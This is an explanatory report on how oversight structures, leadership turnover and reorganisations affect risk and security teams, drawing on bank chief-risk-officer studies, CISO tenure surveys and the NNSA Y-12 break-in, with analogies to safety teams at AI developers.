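American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007) observed that chief risk officers were gaining power just as risk management seemed to have failed across the industry. Sociologists later argued that the two developments were connected.

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied the use of derivatives at 157 large US banks between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a loan or a currency. Many banks appointed chief risk officers (CROs) after regulators tried to restrain risk-taking in the early 2000s, yet their holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives soared. The researchers concluded that the appointments had contributed to the increase, and proposed two explanations.

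The first concerns what CROs were trying to achieve. Compliance staff usually exaggerate what the law demands because this makes their own jobs more important, according to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a summary of a talk by Dobbin. CROs, who were trained differently, aimed for the highest risk-adjusted return, meaning the most profit for a given amount of risk. Kim Pernell said in an American Sociological Association press release that they came to see the safety margins banks kept below their limits as a waste of shareholders' money.

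Suppose a bank's rules allow it to risk losing $100 million in a bad month, but its managers stay near $70 million because they don't trust their own estimates. A new CRO brings better models and tells them they can safely go to $95 million. She has broken no rule and may have measured the risk more accurately than anyone before her. But the bank's room for error has shrunk from $30 million to $5 million, and complex derivatives are a convenient way to use up what remains.

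The second explanation, which the researchers call organizational licensing, is that once a bank has a senior executive for risk, the managers of its trading desks may feel that someone else is handling risk and watch their own traders less closely. For example, desk managers might stop 60 of every 100 reckless trades, so that 40 go through. The bank then hires a CRO, who stops half of the trades the managers miss. If the managers stay as careful as before, only 20 go through. If they relax and stop only ten, 45 go through, which is more than before the bank hired the CRO.

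A bank that plans to expand in derivatives might well hire a CRO first, and the plan would then have caused both the appointment and the purchases. Ellul and Yerramilli's results make this plausible, since banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have a higher index. More derivatives also don't necessarily make a bank riskier, because banks use some of them as insurance. In their main estimates, banks that traded more derivatives had, if anything, slightly lower tail risk. However, their figures cover all kinds of derivatives, and the new and untested ones may have been riskier.

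Chief executives and fund managers also had an interest in derivatives, and an earlier paper, *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin, 2016), considered their influence as well. CROs differed in how they understood their job. *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes some banks where risk staff wanted an expert voice in important decisions, and others where they wanted to build risk measures into the way the bank judged performance. The $95 million recommendation fits the second kind of office better.

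### A law that made banks appoint risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave researchers a better way to separate the effect of having a CRO from the traits of banks that choose to have one. It required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a CRO as well. The committee had to have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter. The CRO had to report directly to the chief executive and the committee.

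*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, uses data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It first compares banks that the law forced to make these changes with banks that already complied in 2010. It then compares banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it, which are probably similar in most other respects.

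Neither comparison showed that a risk committee or a CRO reduced risk. The first gave weak evidence that appointing a CRO increased it. Risk did fall after the law passed, but other parts of the law, such as its stress tests, may have contributed.

This weakens the case for creating a CRO post, but we can infer much less from it about giving the post power. The researchers suggest that banks may treat the requirement as a nuisance when they appoint a CRO because they must. They could not tell from public documents whether each CRO was competent or really reported to both the chief executive and the committee. They could also have missed a modest benefit, because they studied only 94 banks and the law forced only some of them to change.

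Ellul and Yerramilli defined a CRO more loosely than Balasubramanyan and colleagues, who counted only executives with "risk" in their title. Ellul and Yerramilli also counted chief credit officers with responsibility for the whole bank, so every bank in their sample had a CRO by 2008. The two studies are compatible if having a CRO matters little and having a powerful one matters more. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters, who concluded that the risk committees financial institutions set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

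### Auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors already report directly to the board through its audit committee, as some people want safety teams to do. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) cites studies that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and more success in preventing fraud. Most of this research concerns whether a company has internal auditors and how good they are, and does not isolate the effect of whom they report to.

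In 2010, Norman, Rose and Rose ran an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, varying the level of fraud risk and whether the auditors reported to the audit committee or to management. Auditors who faced a high risk of fraud gave lower risk assessments when they reported to the committee than when they reported to management. Supporters of independence would expect auditors to be franker with the committee. The auditors also saw more personal danger in telling the committee that the risk was high.

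A more powerful audience makes a warning more useful, but it also makes a false alarm more damaging to the person who gives it. If an auditor tells a finance manager that the controls on payments look weak, they can discuss it, and the manager may fix the problem or point out something the auditor has missed. If she tells the audit committee the same thing, it sounds like an accusation. Directors may order an investigation, and she has to keep working with the people under suspicion. If the suspicion proves wrong, the whole board will remember who raised it.

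The experiment avoids the main weakness of the bank studies, because differences between companies cannot explain the result. But an auditor in an experiment has no history with the committee, and years of fair treatment might make her less afraid of it. A softened warning to the board may also be more useful than a frank one to management, particularly if the managers are committing the fraud.

### When independence helps

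Independence seems to help when the control officer has high standing and the board meets often. It can be harmful when colleagues stop checking their own work, or when the officer wants to take as much risk as permitted. An AI developer that moved its head of safety under the board could see either result.

Suppose the head of safety has to take the evaluation lead's finding to a board committee nine days before the release. If the committee meets once a quarter, the minimum for banks under Dodd-Frank, there is only about a one in ten chance that it will meet in those nine days, so he would probably have to ask for a special meeting. The auditors in the experiment seem to have wanted to avoid that kind of alarming step. If the committee routinely received every test result, good or bad, it would see the finding without his having to accuse anyone.

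His goals also matter. Suppose the company tolerates a failure rate of up to 10%, and a later filter fails in 9% of attempts. If the company pays him partly for helping models reach the market, he has reason to consider the model ready to ship, much as the CRO saw $30 million of unused room. If it instead judges him on the dangers that turn up after release, he has reason to ask how accurate the 9% is.

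The research group may also become less careful, testing its filter less thoroughly once an independent team has the job of finding faults. To counter this, the company could keep the head of research responsible for failures and count how many faults his engineers catch before the safety team starts testing. A fall in that number after the safety team gains independence would suggest that the engineers are testing less thoroughly. Nobody appears to have tested these remedies at an AI developer, and the bank studies support them only indirectly.

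### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

A bank's CRO works under public supervisors, who can question the bank about its risks and require changes. This gives even a weak CRO some leverage, because managers know that an outsider may later ask why they ignored a warning. Supervision also complicates the evidence because, as Ellul and Yerramilli point out, a bank may appoint a CRO mainly to satisfy its supervisors. An AI developer under less supervision would have less reason to create a post with no real influence, but if it did, outsiders would be less likely to notice.

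The law also defines the chief risk officer's role at large US banks and specifies whom the officer must report to. Bank studies therefore cannot show what happens when executives define the job of the officer who restrains them, as they mostly do at AI developers.

Banks have long records of losses. A lender with 100,000 mortgages learns every month how many borrowers have stopped paying, and can compare this with what its risk managers predicted. Schuett points out that dangerous abilities can emerge in AI models unpredictably and go undetected, and that the risks are inherently hard to assess. A head of safety who asks for a delay may have no past disasters to cite and no accepted unit for measuring the danger, and so probably depends more on standing with executives than a chief risk officer does. Even with their long records, banks did not avoid the financial crisis. One explanation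 is that they judged risk from past experience and neglected events that seemed very unlikely.

The bank studies measure harm mainly through share prices and profits. If an AI model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, most of the damage would fall on people who own no shares in the developer, and its share price might hardly move. A similar study of AI developers would need to measure harm to outsiders directly. The findings about people relaxing when someone else is in charge, or softening bad news for a powerful audience, depend less on how researchers measure losses, so they probably apply most easily to safety teams.

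## What follows when the head of a team leaves

When the head of a safety or security team resigns, observers tend to conclude either that the departure has weakened the team or that the team was already weak and its leader left because nobody was listening. Both can be true of the same resignation, but they call for different responses. The company should try to keep its team heads longer and prepare successors if the departure did the damage. But if the team had already lost its budget or backing, a successor will inherit the same problem, and persuading the old head to stay would only have hidden it.

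Research on companies and US states shows that departures and security problems tend to occur together. The evidence that departures cause the problems is much weaker, and the clearest finding is that executives lose their jobs because of breaches.

### How a departure can weaken a team

The head of a team knows things that nobody has written down, such as which tests gave false alarms last year and why the team abandoned an earlier safeguard. A deputy can reconstruct some of this from the files, though this is probably harder in a safety team that invented its own tests.

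A leader's departure also disrupts long projects. According to SecurityWeek's *The CISO Carousel and Its Effect on Enterprise Cybersecurity*, major security projects can outlast a CISO's tenure, and the next CISO may want to do them differently. Suppose a head of safety starts a twelve-month project to automate the team's tests and leaves after eight months. The company takes six months to find a successor, who needs another three to decide whether to continue. The last four months of work then start nine months late. A developer that releases a model every four months would release two more models during the delay without the automated tests.

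A team can realistically go six months without a permanent head. The *2024 Deloitte–NASCIO Cybersecurity Study*, a survey by a consultancy and the association of US state CIOs, warns that states can take that long or longer to replace a chief information security officer. Colleagues know that an interim head's appointment will end, so a research manager who dislikes a request can wait for the successor. The interim head also has little reason to start anything that takes a year. These effects are plausible but hard to measure, because a postponed request leaves no record of a refusal.

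Other members of the team may follow the head out, but judging whether the head's departure caused them to leave requires an estimate of how many would have left anyway. In a survey of more than 500 security professionals by IANS and Artico Search (IANS, 2026), only 34% planned to stay with their current employer. Many people who plan to leave never do, but three resignations from a team of ten analysts in the year after the head leaves may not be unusual. A better test is whether more analysts resign that year than in the year before.

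Egon Zehnder's *High CISO Turnover* adds "reform fatigue", which staff develop after several new heads have each announced a new strategy. It also says that instability makes it harder to develop future leaders inside the team, so one departure may make the next vacancy harder to fill. Egon Zehnder recruits executives, so it has an interest in making a bad appointment look expensive. But the point about future leaders is reasonable, because a deputy who has never attended a meeting of the advisory group will have little standing there as interim head.

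Deloitte and NASCIO recommend more succession planning, particularly to preserve a CISO's relationships with universities, local governments and federal officials. But Ken Weeks, New Hampshire's CISO, told StateScoop he doubted that most states' civil service systems allowed it. He compared the result to hockey, where "somebody goes down…next person up". A private company has more freedom to choose a deputy in advance and take that person to important meetings.

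### How a departure can help

A new head did not design the existing tests, so she loses nothing by criticising them. She might notice that the evaluators have used the same 50 break-in tasks for a year, and that the engineers have been training the filter on them. Her predecessor could have noticed this too, but acknowledging it would have meant admitting that a year of reassuring results meant little.

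The old head may also have been bad at the job. Suppose a team finds eight serious faults a quarter under a weak head, six under an interim head and 12 under a typical successor. If the company takes two quarters to replace the weak head, the team misses four faults it would otherwise have found, and makes up for this in the successor's first quarter. But if the company loses a strong head, whose team was finding 14 faults a quarter, the team misses 16 faults during the vacancy and two more in each later quarter. A study that averaged both kinds of departure might find almost no effect.

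Whether teams more often lose good or poor managers depends on why heads leave. SecurityWeek describes some CISOs who have outgrown their post and want a bigger budget and more authority elsewhere. Others burn out, or leave before a breach that they expect but lack the resources to prevent. Neither group consists mainly of poor managers. Dismissals might remove weaker leaders, but SecurityWeek also reports a widespread view that companies use CISOs as scapegoats for breaches beyond their control.

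### Where the tenure figures come from

Articles about CISO turnover usually cite an average tenure of between 18 and 39 months. The lowest figures have the least support. SecurityWeek writes that the average is "said to sit between 18 to 24 months" and gives no source. Myers's *The CISO Dilemma*, a paper from the recruitment firm Korn Ferry, attributes a range of 18 to 26 months to unnamed "studies". Egon Zehnder cites a study by the research firm Ponemon Institute for the claim that many CISOs last only two years, which is not an average.

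The 26-month figure comes from research by the internet company Nominet, according to Information Security Buzz's *Average Tenure Of CISOs Is Just 26 Months* (2020), which blames stress and burnout for the short tenure. The 39-month figure comes from a 2025 survey of over 500 security leaders by the recruitment firm Hitch Partners, reported in Gooding's *Survey Finds Over Half of CISOs Manage 10+ Security Areas* (2025). Hitch Partners' *2026 Global CISO Leadership Report* (2026) gave an average time in the current post of 44 months at public companies and 36 at private ones. The average was 28 months at companies with fewer than 500 employees and 47 at mid-sized companies. Hitch Partners counts the most senior security leader as the CISO whatever the person's title, so its figures include some vice-presidents and senior directors.

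Other surveys suggest that CISOs stay longer than 18 months on average. Forrester's *The Pay Gap Isn’t The Only Problem For Women In CISO Roles* gives average tenures of 3.8 and 5.4 years for different groups in a sample of 378 CISOs. Tenable's *CISOs Tell All* (2022) describes a 2022 survey of 327 CISOs in which 77% had held their post for at least three years, up from 56% in 2021. The change is so large that the 2021 and 2022 surveys probably reached different kinds of people. Even so, both percentages are far above the 14% or so that would be expected if CISOs left at a steady rate and stayed 18 months on average.

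IANS and Artico Search's *2025 CISO Comp Report Snapshot* (2025) found that 15% of 566 CISOs in the United States and Canada had changed employers in the past year, up from 11% the year before. IANS (2025) called this turnover rate the highest in six years.

### Why the figures disagree

If each CISO has a 15% chance of leaving every year, the average stay is about 6.7 years (1 / 0.15), roughly twice the longest commonly cited average of 39 months. At the previous year's rate of 11%, the average stay would be about nine years. About 31% of CISOs would have to leave each year for the average to be 39 months, and about 67% for it to be 18 months.

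Part of the gap arises because IANS and Artico Search surveyed working CISOs and asked whether they had changed employers. This leaves out the vacancies created by CISOs who retired, became consultants, lost their job and had not found another, or took a different post at the same company. These other exits could conceivably account for 16 posts in 100, about as many as the moves between employers, which would bring the total to 31. They could not conceivably account for the 52 needed to bring it to 67.

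Newly created posts explain more of the gap. Hitch Partners asked how long CISOs had been in their current role, and nobody can have held a post for longer than it has existed. Suppose a group of companies all created the post four years ago and 15% of the holders have left each year since. The average tenure so far would be about three years, the same as Hitch Partners found at private companies, but at that departure rate CISOs in the group would eventually stay for 6.7 years on average.

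An average is also a poor guide to how many posts change hands quickly. *The CISO Has Left the Building* (2026), an article from the research firm EMA, criticises the "oft-cited 32-month average" for this reason and reports how tenure varies across organisations. The table compares the article's results with the tenures expected under two constant rates of departure.

| Time in post | EMA's survey | 15% leave each year | Average stay of 39 months |
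|---|---|---|---|
| Under two years | 22% | 28% | 46% |
| Two to five years | 46% | 28% | 33% |
| Five years or more | 32% | 44% | 21% |

EMA found even fewer newcomers than a rate of 15% would produce, and its share of long-serving CISOs is about halfway between the two columns. The largest group in its data has a tenure of middling length, although EMA says organisations either lose CISOs constantly or keep them for a long time. The better-documented figures suggest that many CISOs stay for three to six years. None of these figures covers heads of AI safety teams, whose posts are newer than those of CISOs.

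### How long a chain of managers lasts

A team depends on several people above it, so it can lose support even if its own head stays. Suppose each of these people has a 15% chance of leaving in any year. The head of safety then has a 72% chance of still being there after two years (0.85 × 0.85). The chance that both the head and the executive above are still there is 52%. With the chief executive included, it falls to 38%, so the team would more likely than not lose at least one of the three within two years.

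This calculation assumes that departures are independent, but often they aren't. New chief executives bring in people they trust and may dismiss those they inherited, as Twitter's did within two months. Several executives can lose their jobs after a serious breach. Colleagues also leave together to start a company. In government, an election can replace a chain of officials. Route Fifty's *From technologist to ‘digital governor’* (2025) reported that state CIO posts had changed hands 44 times since 2023, and that more changes might follow because 36 states would elect governors in 2026.

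Linked departures have two opposite effects on a team. The table compares three managers who leave independently with three who only leave together. Real companies fall between these two cases.

| After two years | Independent departures | Departures only together |
|---|---|---|
| All three remain | 38% | 72% |
| One or two have left | 60% | 0% |
| All three have left | 2% | 28% |

The team on the right is more likely to keep all its managers, but far more likely to lose everyone who remembers why it has its own reserve of chips. If only the head or the executive above leaves, the one who stays can explain old promises to the newcomer. A company whose managers leave together loses this protection, and several years without departures won't reveal the risk.

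### Breaches that lead to departures

The best evidence about breaches and turnover concerns CIOs. Banker and Feng (2019), in *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover*, found that a breach caused by deficient systems made a CIO 72% more likely to leave. If ten of every 100 CIOs normally left each year, about 17 would leave after such a breach. Banker and Feng found no such link for breaches caused by criminal fraud or human error.

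In an article for LSE Business Review, Banker and Feng describe how they identified forced CIO departures. They studied 348 companies from a magazine's annual lists of 500 technology users between 2008 and 2016. They treated the highest-ranking IT officer as the CIO and looked for changes of name from one year to the next, excluding retirements, promotions, deaths and changes caused by mergers. A CIO who left for a better job elsewhere could apparently still count as forced out, so the study may include some voluntary departures.

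The researchers sorted the breaches by cause because they expected boards to punish executives only for what they control. A CIO is responsible for an unpatched payment system but can do little about an employee who has legitimate access to customers' records and sells them. The results for other executives fit this idea. Chief executives, whose responsibilities are broader, were more likely to leave after system failures and also after human errors. Finance chiefs were not more likely to leave after any kind of breach.

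This pattern makes it likely that breaches lead to departures, because a CIO's departure is unlikely to cause only the breaches for which a board would blame a CIO. But a badly run IT department could cause both the breach and the dismissal, in which case the departure would again be a symptom. Banker and Feng also warn that firing an executive may be only symbolic if the company changes nothing else.

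If breaches lead to departures, the departures can look as though they cause breaches, and the same is true of new reporting lines. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies suffer a breach in some year, and that 17% of CIOs leave after a breach and 10% leave otherwise. By the end of the year, 107 companies have lost their CIO, and 17 of those (16%) had a breach. Of the 893 that kept their CIO, 83 (9%) had one. A researcher who ignored the order of events would find a 71% higher breach rate at companies that lost their CIO, although no departure caused a breach. The same caution applies to the links between executive turnover and breaches in Kwon's dissertation.

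### Turnover below the top

Leaders may matter less than the people who do the daily work. *From Departure to Breach* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a machine-learning model to identify IT employees at every level from their job titles, and found that companies with higher IT turnover were more likely to suffer a data breach. Hiring new IT staff did not offset this.

One explanation is that people who leave take knowledge that recruits cannot quickly replace. A server whose administrator has left may go without updates because nobody else knows it exists. Leavers can also take data. EMA reports that 92% of CISOs whose organisation had a material data loss in 2025 attributed it to departing employees, up from 73% the year before. At an AI developer, it would therefore be important to remove a departing employee's access to model weights the day they leave.

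But bad management could explain the whole result equally well. A company that overworks its IT staff and postpones repairs would lose both employees and data. New recruits would not help, because they would work under the same managers. The finding that hiring did not offset turnover therefore does not favour either explanation. Breaches could also cause turnover, if staff resign after months of repairing the damage.

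The study suggests also looking at exits below the head of a safety team. The team may lose less if the head resigns and the eight evaluators who run the tests stay than if the head stays and five of the evaluators leave.

### The security chiefs of US states

Data on US states are unusually complete because every state has a CISO and the Deloitte–NASCIO surveys reach all of them. The median tenure fell from 30 months in 2022 to 23 months in 2024, and 23 states appointed a new CISO in those two years.

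Later accounts make these numbers look worse by calling a median an average. Route Fifty's *Amid tight budgets and talent gaps, the job of state technology chief* (2024) called the 23 months an average, and NASCIO and Deloitte's *2026 NASCIO-Deloitte Cybersecurity Study* (2026) also refers to a past "average" of less than two years. A few long-serving CISOs raise the average without changing the median. If CISOs left at a steady rate, a median of 23 months would correspond to an average of about 33.

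States were also replacing their CISOs about as fast in 2014 as in 2024. Stateline's *Elections Shake Up Top State IT Jobs* (2014) reported that half the states had a different CISO than two years earlier, and that half of those earlier CISOs had then held the post for less than two years. With only 50 or so posts, the departure of a few veterans can shift the median tenure by several months.

The 2026 survey contains no new tenure figure, but it shows a sharp fall in CISOs' confidence. Only 22% of state CISOs were very or extremely confident that their state's information was safe from cyberthreats, compared with 48% in 2022. The share who said that their staff had the skills they needed also fell to 22%, from 47% in 2024. The turnover of the preceding years may have contributed, but budgets also tightened. In 2026, 16% of CISOs reported a budget cut, whereas none had in 2024. Tighter budgets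 could both lower confidence and drive CISOs away. A new CISO may also be more willing than the one who built the programme to admit that it is weak, so some of the fall may reflect franker answers rather than worse security.

Researchers could use the surveys to answer part of this question by checking whether confidence and skills fell further in the 23 states that changed their CISO between 2022 and 2024 than in the other states. The published results, however, show only national totals.

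According to Stateline, pay was the main reason for turnover among state CISOs in 2014. A CISO could earn $250,000 to $500,000 a year in the private sector, far more than a state could offer. A departure over pay is weak evidence about the team's condition, although the most capable CISOs probably get the most offers. Formal authority did not keep CISOs in the post, but a successor can inherit it. In 2024, 98% of state CISOs had their authority set out in a law, order or similar instrument.

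### Cause or symptom

A single resignation is weak evidence that a team was already in trouble. Suppose that one safety team in four is in trouble because it has lost its backing, and that heads of such teams have a 30% chance of leaving in any year, compared with 10% for the rest. Then 15% of all heads leave each year, half of them from teams in trouble, so a resignation would raise the probability that a team is in trouble from 25% to 50%. If the successor also leaves within a year, it rises to 75%. A second departure therefore gives an outsider much better grounds for concern than the first, unless the second head was already planning a short stay.

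The order of events helps show whether a head's resignation was a symptom or a cause of a team's decline. If the team's budget, its share of chips and the number of its findings that led to a fix all fell in the year before the head resigned, the resignation was at least partly a symptom. If they were steady and fell only afterwards, it was more likely a cause, though a well-informed head may leave on learning of a cut that takes effect the next year. A resignation can also be both. A head who loses an ally on the executive team may win fewer disputes and resign, after which an interim head wins fewer still.

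The clearest evidence would come from heads who leave for reasons unrelated to the team, such as illness or a spouse's job. AI developers have so few safety heads that such cases would accumulate slowly. Elections for state governor may be more useful because their dates are fixed years in advance, regardless of the condition of a state's computer security. Researchers could compare two groups of states that held elections: those where a new governor replaced the CIO and CISO, and those that kept both. They would still have to account for other changes that new governors make, including changes to the security budget.

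## What follows when a team is moved, merged or split

A safety or security team can become less effective for months after a reorganisation, even if it keeps its leader, staff and budget. Its members have to work out again who decides what, whom to ask for help and which tasks are still theirs. This disruption occurs whether the new reporting line is better or worse than the old one, so a company that only compares the two organisation charts will overlook it.

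The longest record of such changes comes from the programme that protects US nuclear weapons sites. The government has reorganised this programme repeatedly since 1999. Months after one change, auditors found that duties were still undefined and that oversight differed from site to site as a result. They did not find that reorganising the programme had caused a security failure. Investigators of a serious break-in in 2012 put more weight on weak federal oversight and the division of security work between two contractors than on the reorganisations.

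### The costs of a transition

When a developer splits its safety team among several product groups, managers will probably remember to assign the large duties, such as testing for biological dangers, but they may overlook small ones, such as keeping the list of tests that gave false alarms. Suppose the team has 32 duties and each independently has a 95% chance of getting a clear new owner. There is then an 81% chance that at least one duty is left without a clear owner, and people may not notice until a release depends on it.

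Splitting a team also weakens informal contacts. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of colleagues. If the company splits it into two groups of five, 25 of those pairs no longer share a manager or a weekly meeting. Moving the whole team keeps all 45 pairs together but can cut it off from useful people elsewhere, such as an engineer who knew which chips were idle. The team may build better contacts in its new surroundings, but this takes time.

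Reorganising also takes up working time, as staff apply for posts and rewrite procedures. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much better the new arrangement is and how long it lasts. Suppose a team normally finds 12 serious faults a quarter, finds only eight in each of the two quarters after a move, and then finds 13 a quarter. It finds eight fewer faults than normal in the first two quarters and needs eight quarters at the higher rate to make up the difference. If the company reorganises every year and the pattern repeats, the team finds 42 faults a year instead of 48. But if the new arrangement raised the rate to 16, the team would make up the difference by the end of the first year.

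### Nuclear sites without their inspectors

In 1999 a presidential advisory board blamed poor security at the nuclear weapons laboratories partly on "organizational disarray" and called for much simpler lines of authority. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) as a partly separate agency inside the Department of Energy. This history comes from *Nuclear Security* (2014), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

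Contractors run NNSA's sites and provide most of their security. A federal office at each site oversees the contractors, and a security office at headquarters coordinates the programme. The chief of the headquarters security office reports to the head of NNSA and has direct access to the Secretary of Energy. The Department of Energy has also had its own staff to write security policy and carry out independent inspections.

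Until December 2002, NNSA's operations offices inspected the contractors' security once a year. In each inspection, called a survey, a team of experts covered 32 subjects in about two weeks. NNSA then abolished the operations offices and divided their duties among the site offices and a service centre. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2003), officials at the site offices said they had received no formal notice of their new security duties. NNSA had not finished the manual defining those duties, and did not expect to complete the new structure before September 2004.

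In the meantime, each site office did what it thought appropriate. Of the seven that GAO visited, three still used surveys. The other four had switched or were switching to "surveillance", in which one or a few local officials examine parts of a contractor's security during the year. NNSA argued this was as thorough, and GAO accepted that officials who look more often may find faults sooner. But the department's policy staff said surveillance broke the department's rules because it gave no comprehensive view. NNSA had not issued guidance to settle the matter.

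The reorganisation also moved duties faster than it moved people. Each site office wanted 10 to 14 security staff, but five of the seven had or expected two to six vacancies. Some employees did not want to move to the sites, and NNSA had frozen hiring. The agency planned to lend experts between sites until it could move them permanently, which officials thought might take one or two years. It also intended to cut its federal staff by 20% by the end of fiscal year 2004.

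GAO did not try to measure whether the sites had become less secure, and some of the weaknesses it found predated the abolition of the operations offices. It examined 43 contractor plans for correcting security faults, dated between 1999 and 2002, and fewer than half showed the required analysis of the cause.

By June 2004, the reorganisation had also made lines of authority clearer and improved communication, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2004). This suggests that some of the confusion was temporary. But according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, GAO later concluded that NNSA had yet to build an effective security organisation and could not show that it was meeting all its security objectives at every site. GAO also told the department and NNSA to define their working relationship and decide how to resolve conflicts. The reorganisation had simplified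 the layers within NNSA but had not settled where its authority ended and the department's began.

### The break-in at Y-12

Early on 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons, and defaced the building that holds highly enriched uranium. The first guard to respond did not notice them until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

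One contractor ran the cameras and sensors at Y-12, while another employed the guards under a separate contract with NNSA. A camera covering the place where the trespassers entered had been out of service for about six months. Guards said they often learned of a broken device only when they tried to use it. Their employer had raised many concerns about an $85 million programme to install new security equipment, and a working group from both contractors judged some of them significant. The project manager, who worked for the equipment contractor, put off many of these as later improvements.

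The two contractors had failed to coordinate before. In 2006 the inspector general found that the gun ports in 90 new concrete barriers were too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guards' employer could have passed on the correct measurements before construction but didn't. This problem at Y-12 came from divided ownership and would not have disappeared once people got used to the arrangement. A split safety team could fail in the same way if the staff who run the tests and the staff who maintain the filters answer to different managers.

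A change in oversight from 2009 onwards made such problems harder to catch. NNSA gave contractors more authority to accept security risks, and NNSA and the department cut back their own inspections and relied more on the contractors' self-assessments. NNSA's reviewers identified about $53 million in possible savings from the reforms, and some officials said that they could now look for the causes of problems instead of checking compliance. But federal officials at Y-12 told the inspector general that they could no longer press for repairs as long as the contractor had a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look. Federal officials and the contractor received a daily list of broken equipment, but neither worked out whether the faults together left part of the site exposed.

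Four months before the break-in, federal staff at Y-12 watched the contractor inspect itself and concluded that its tests of some motion sensors were too weak. The contractor had used the new flexibility to exempt itself from stricter tests. According to GAO, other NNSA officials at the site ultimately decided that this was not a security vulnerability. The dispute illustrates how unclear the limits of the contractor's authority had become, though these sensors may not have been the ones that mattered in the July break-in.

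The reforms alone do not explain the break-in. They applied to all of NNSA's sites, but a later department review found that the conditions behind the break-in were concentrated at Y-12. Other sites had applied the reforms more cautiously. Los Alamos rejected five of 24 recommendations from a headquarters review, partly because they would probably have increased risk, and some site offices kept doing their own inspections. The absence of similar break-ins at these sites is therefore weak evidence that the reforms were safe.

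After the break-in, NNSA put the guards under the contractor that ran the equipment. Combining two teams can reveal differences in their rules. NNSA had also recently merged its oversight of Y-12 with that of Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas where contractors needed federal approval to use substitutes for broken equipment. Officials in the merged office concluded that Y-12 should have had the same rule.

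Putting one contractor in charge did not by itself connect Y-12's security systems. In August 2015, the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that the site had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without developing a comprehensive way to manage and integrate its security and access controls, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by POGO, a group that monitors the US government. The inspector general's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) notes that the office had recommended an integrated approach across the department in 2004.

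### A split and its reversal

In 2013 NNSA divided its headquarters security office in two, and within months decided to reunite it. A task force set up after the break-in had recommended the split but had also told NNSA to write a plan for the whole security programme first. GAO found that NNSA skipped this step.

| Duty | Before July 2013 | July 2013 to February 2014 | After February 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
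| Managing the programme and putting policy into practice | The security office | Mainly a new headquarters office | The security office |
| Developing NNSA's own security policies | The security office | The security office | No longer a focus of the security office |
| Regular headquarters inspections of sites | None before 2013 | The security office | None |

An acting head of NNSA approved the split in May 2013, and it took effect in July. In September, the next acting head announced that he would reverse it. The stated aim of both changes was to clarify lines of authority and accountability. The split was meant to do this by separating site inspectors from the people who managed the programme, and the reversal by reducing the number of offices that issued instructions. Either argument might justify a permanent structure, but staff had to start an inspection programme and then wind it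 down in less than a year. In February 2014, when the reversal took effect, the department announced that it would also move its own policy staff and independent inspectors into separate new organisations.

Staff at several sites told GAO they heard from headquarters far less often after the break-in, although they could still do their work. Some NNSA officials called the period "chaotic" or "dysfunctional", while others thought the restored office might provide clearer authority. These are opinions from interviews, and it is difficult to say how much of the disruption the reorganisations caused, because NNSA's head and its security chief also left or moved to other posts over the same period. Acting officials filled some of the vacancies.

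Turnover also helped cause the reorganisations, because one acting head approved a new structure and another reversed it before anyone could judge the results. A developer that reorganises its safety team after every change of executive could likewise go through several transitions without learning which structure worked best.

In May 2015 NNSA published the plan that the task force had requested, and in June it published a schedule for carrying it out. GAO then marked its recommendation as implemented, and NNSA's director of security planning said in August 2016 that work on the plan was continuing. This shows that NNSA had a plan and was following it, but not that the sites were safer.

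### More reorganisations, few measurements

Later reports cover the structure and staffing of NNSA as a whole. Officials interviewed for GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2023) credited past changes with benefits such as greater effectiveness in the agency's missions. NNSA had removed layers between its head and the site offices, and an outside panel reported in 2020 that coordination between offices had improved. The benefits of a transition can therefore outweigh its drawbacks, at least in the view of officials who have been through several.

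But NNSA rarely collected evidence to confirm this. Its rules required people proposing a reorganisation to analyse whether it was the most efficient option, but not to check whether data supported their conclusion. When NNSA reorganised again in July 2022, it set only general goals and no measures of success. It moved safety and infrastructure into separate offices, a change that senior officials said was not meant to solve any specific management problem, according to an extract from GAO's report on CBRNE Central. In 2025 GAO found a similar gap in later reforms. By September 2024 NNSA had disbanded the structure for reporting on them without deciding how it would monitor the work that followed.

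NNSA's federal workforce also fell from 1,991 in late 2024 to 1,755 in early 2026, while its workload reached the highest level since the Cold War, according to an October 2026 GAO report described in Defense Daily's *NNSA Workforce Shrank Nearly 12% Amid Nuclear Modernization Push*. GAO reported that NNSA's earlier budget plans had left it about 200 posts below the number recommended in its own 2020 study. These figures do not show how many security posts were empty, but an agency with fewer spare staff will find it harder to cover duties during another reorganisation.

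An AI developer could probably settle who does what more quickly than NNSA, which had to coordinate offices and contractors across several states. A team of ten can go through its list of duties in an afternoon. But that list may be less reliable than NNSA's, because a safety team's tests change with each model, while NNSA's inspectors had a standard set of subjects to cover.

### Facebook's security team

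Facebook instead distributed its central security team among its product and engineering groups in 2018. In March that year, current and former employees told the *New York Times* that the chief security officer, Alex Stamos, planned to leave after disagreements with other executives about how to handle Russian disinformation on the site. They said that Facebook had reassigned his daily duties the previous December and that his team had shrunk from 120 people to three as he oversaw its transfer to other divisions. Stamos replied publicly that he was still fully engaged in his work, although his role had shifted towards new security risks and elections.

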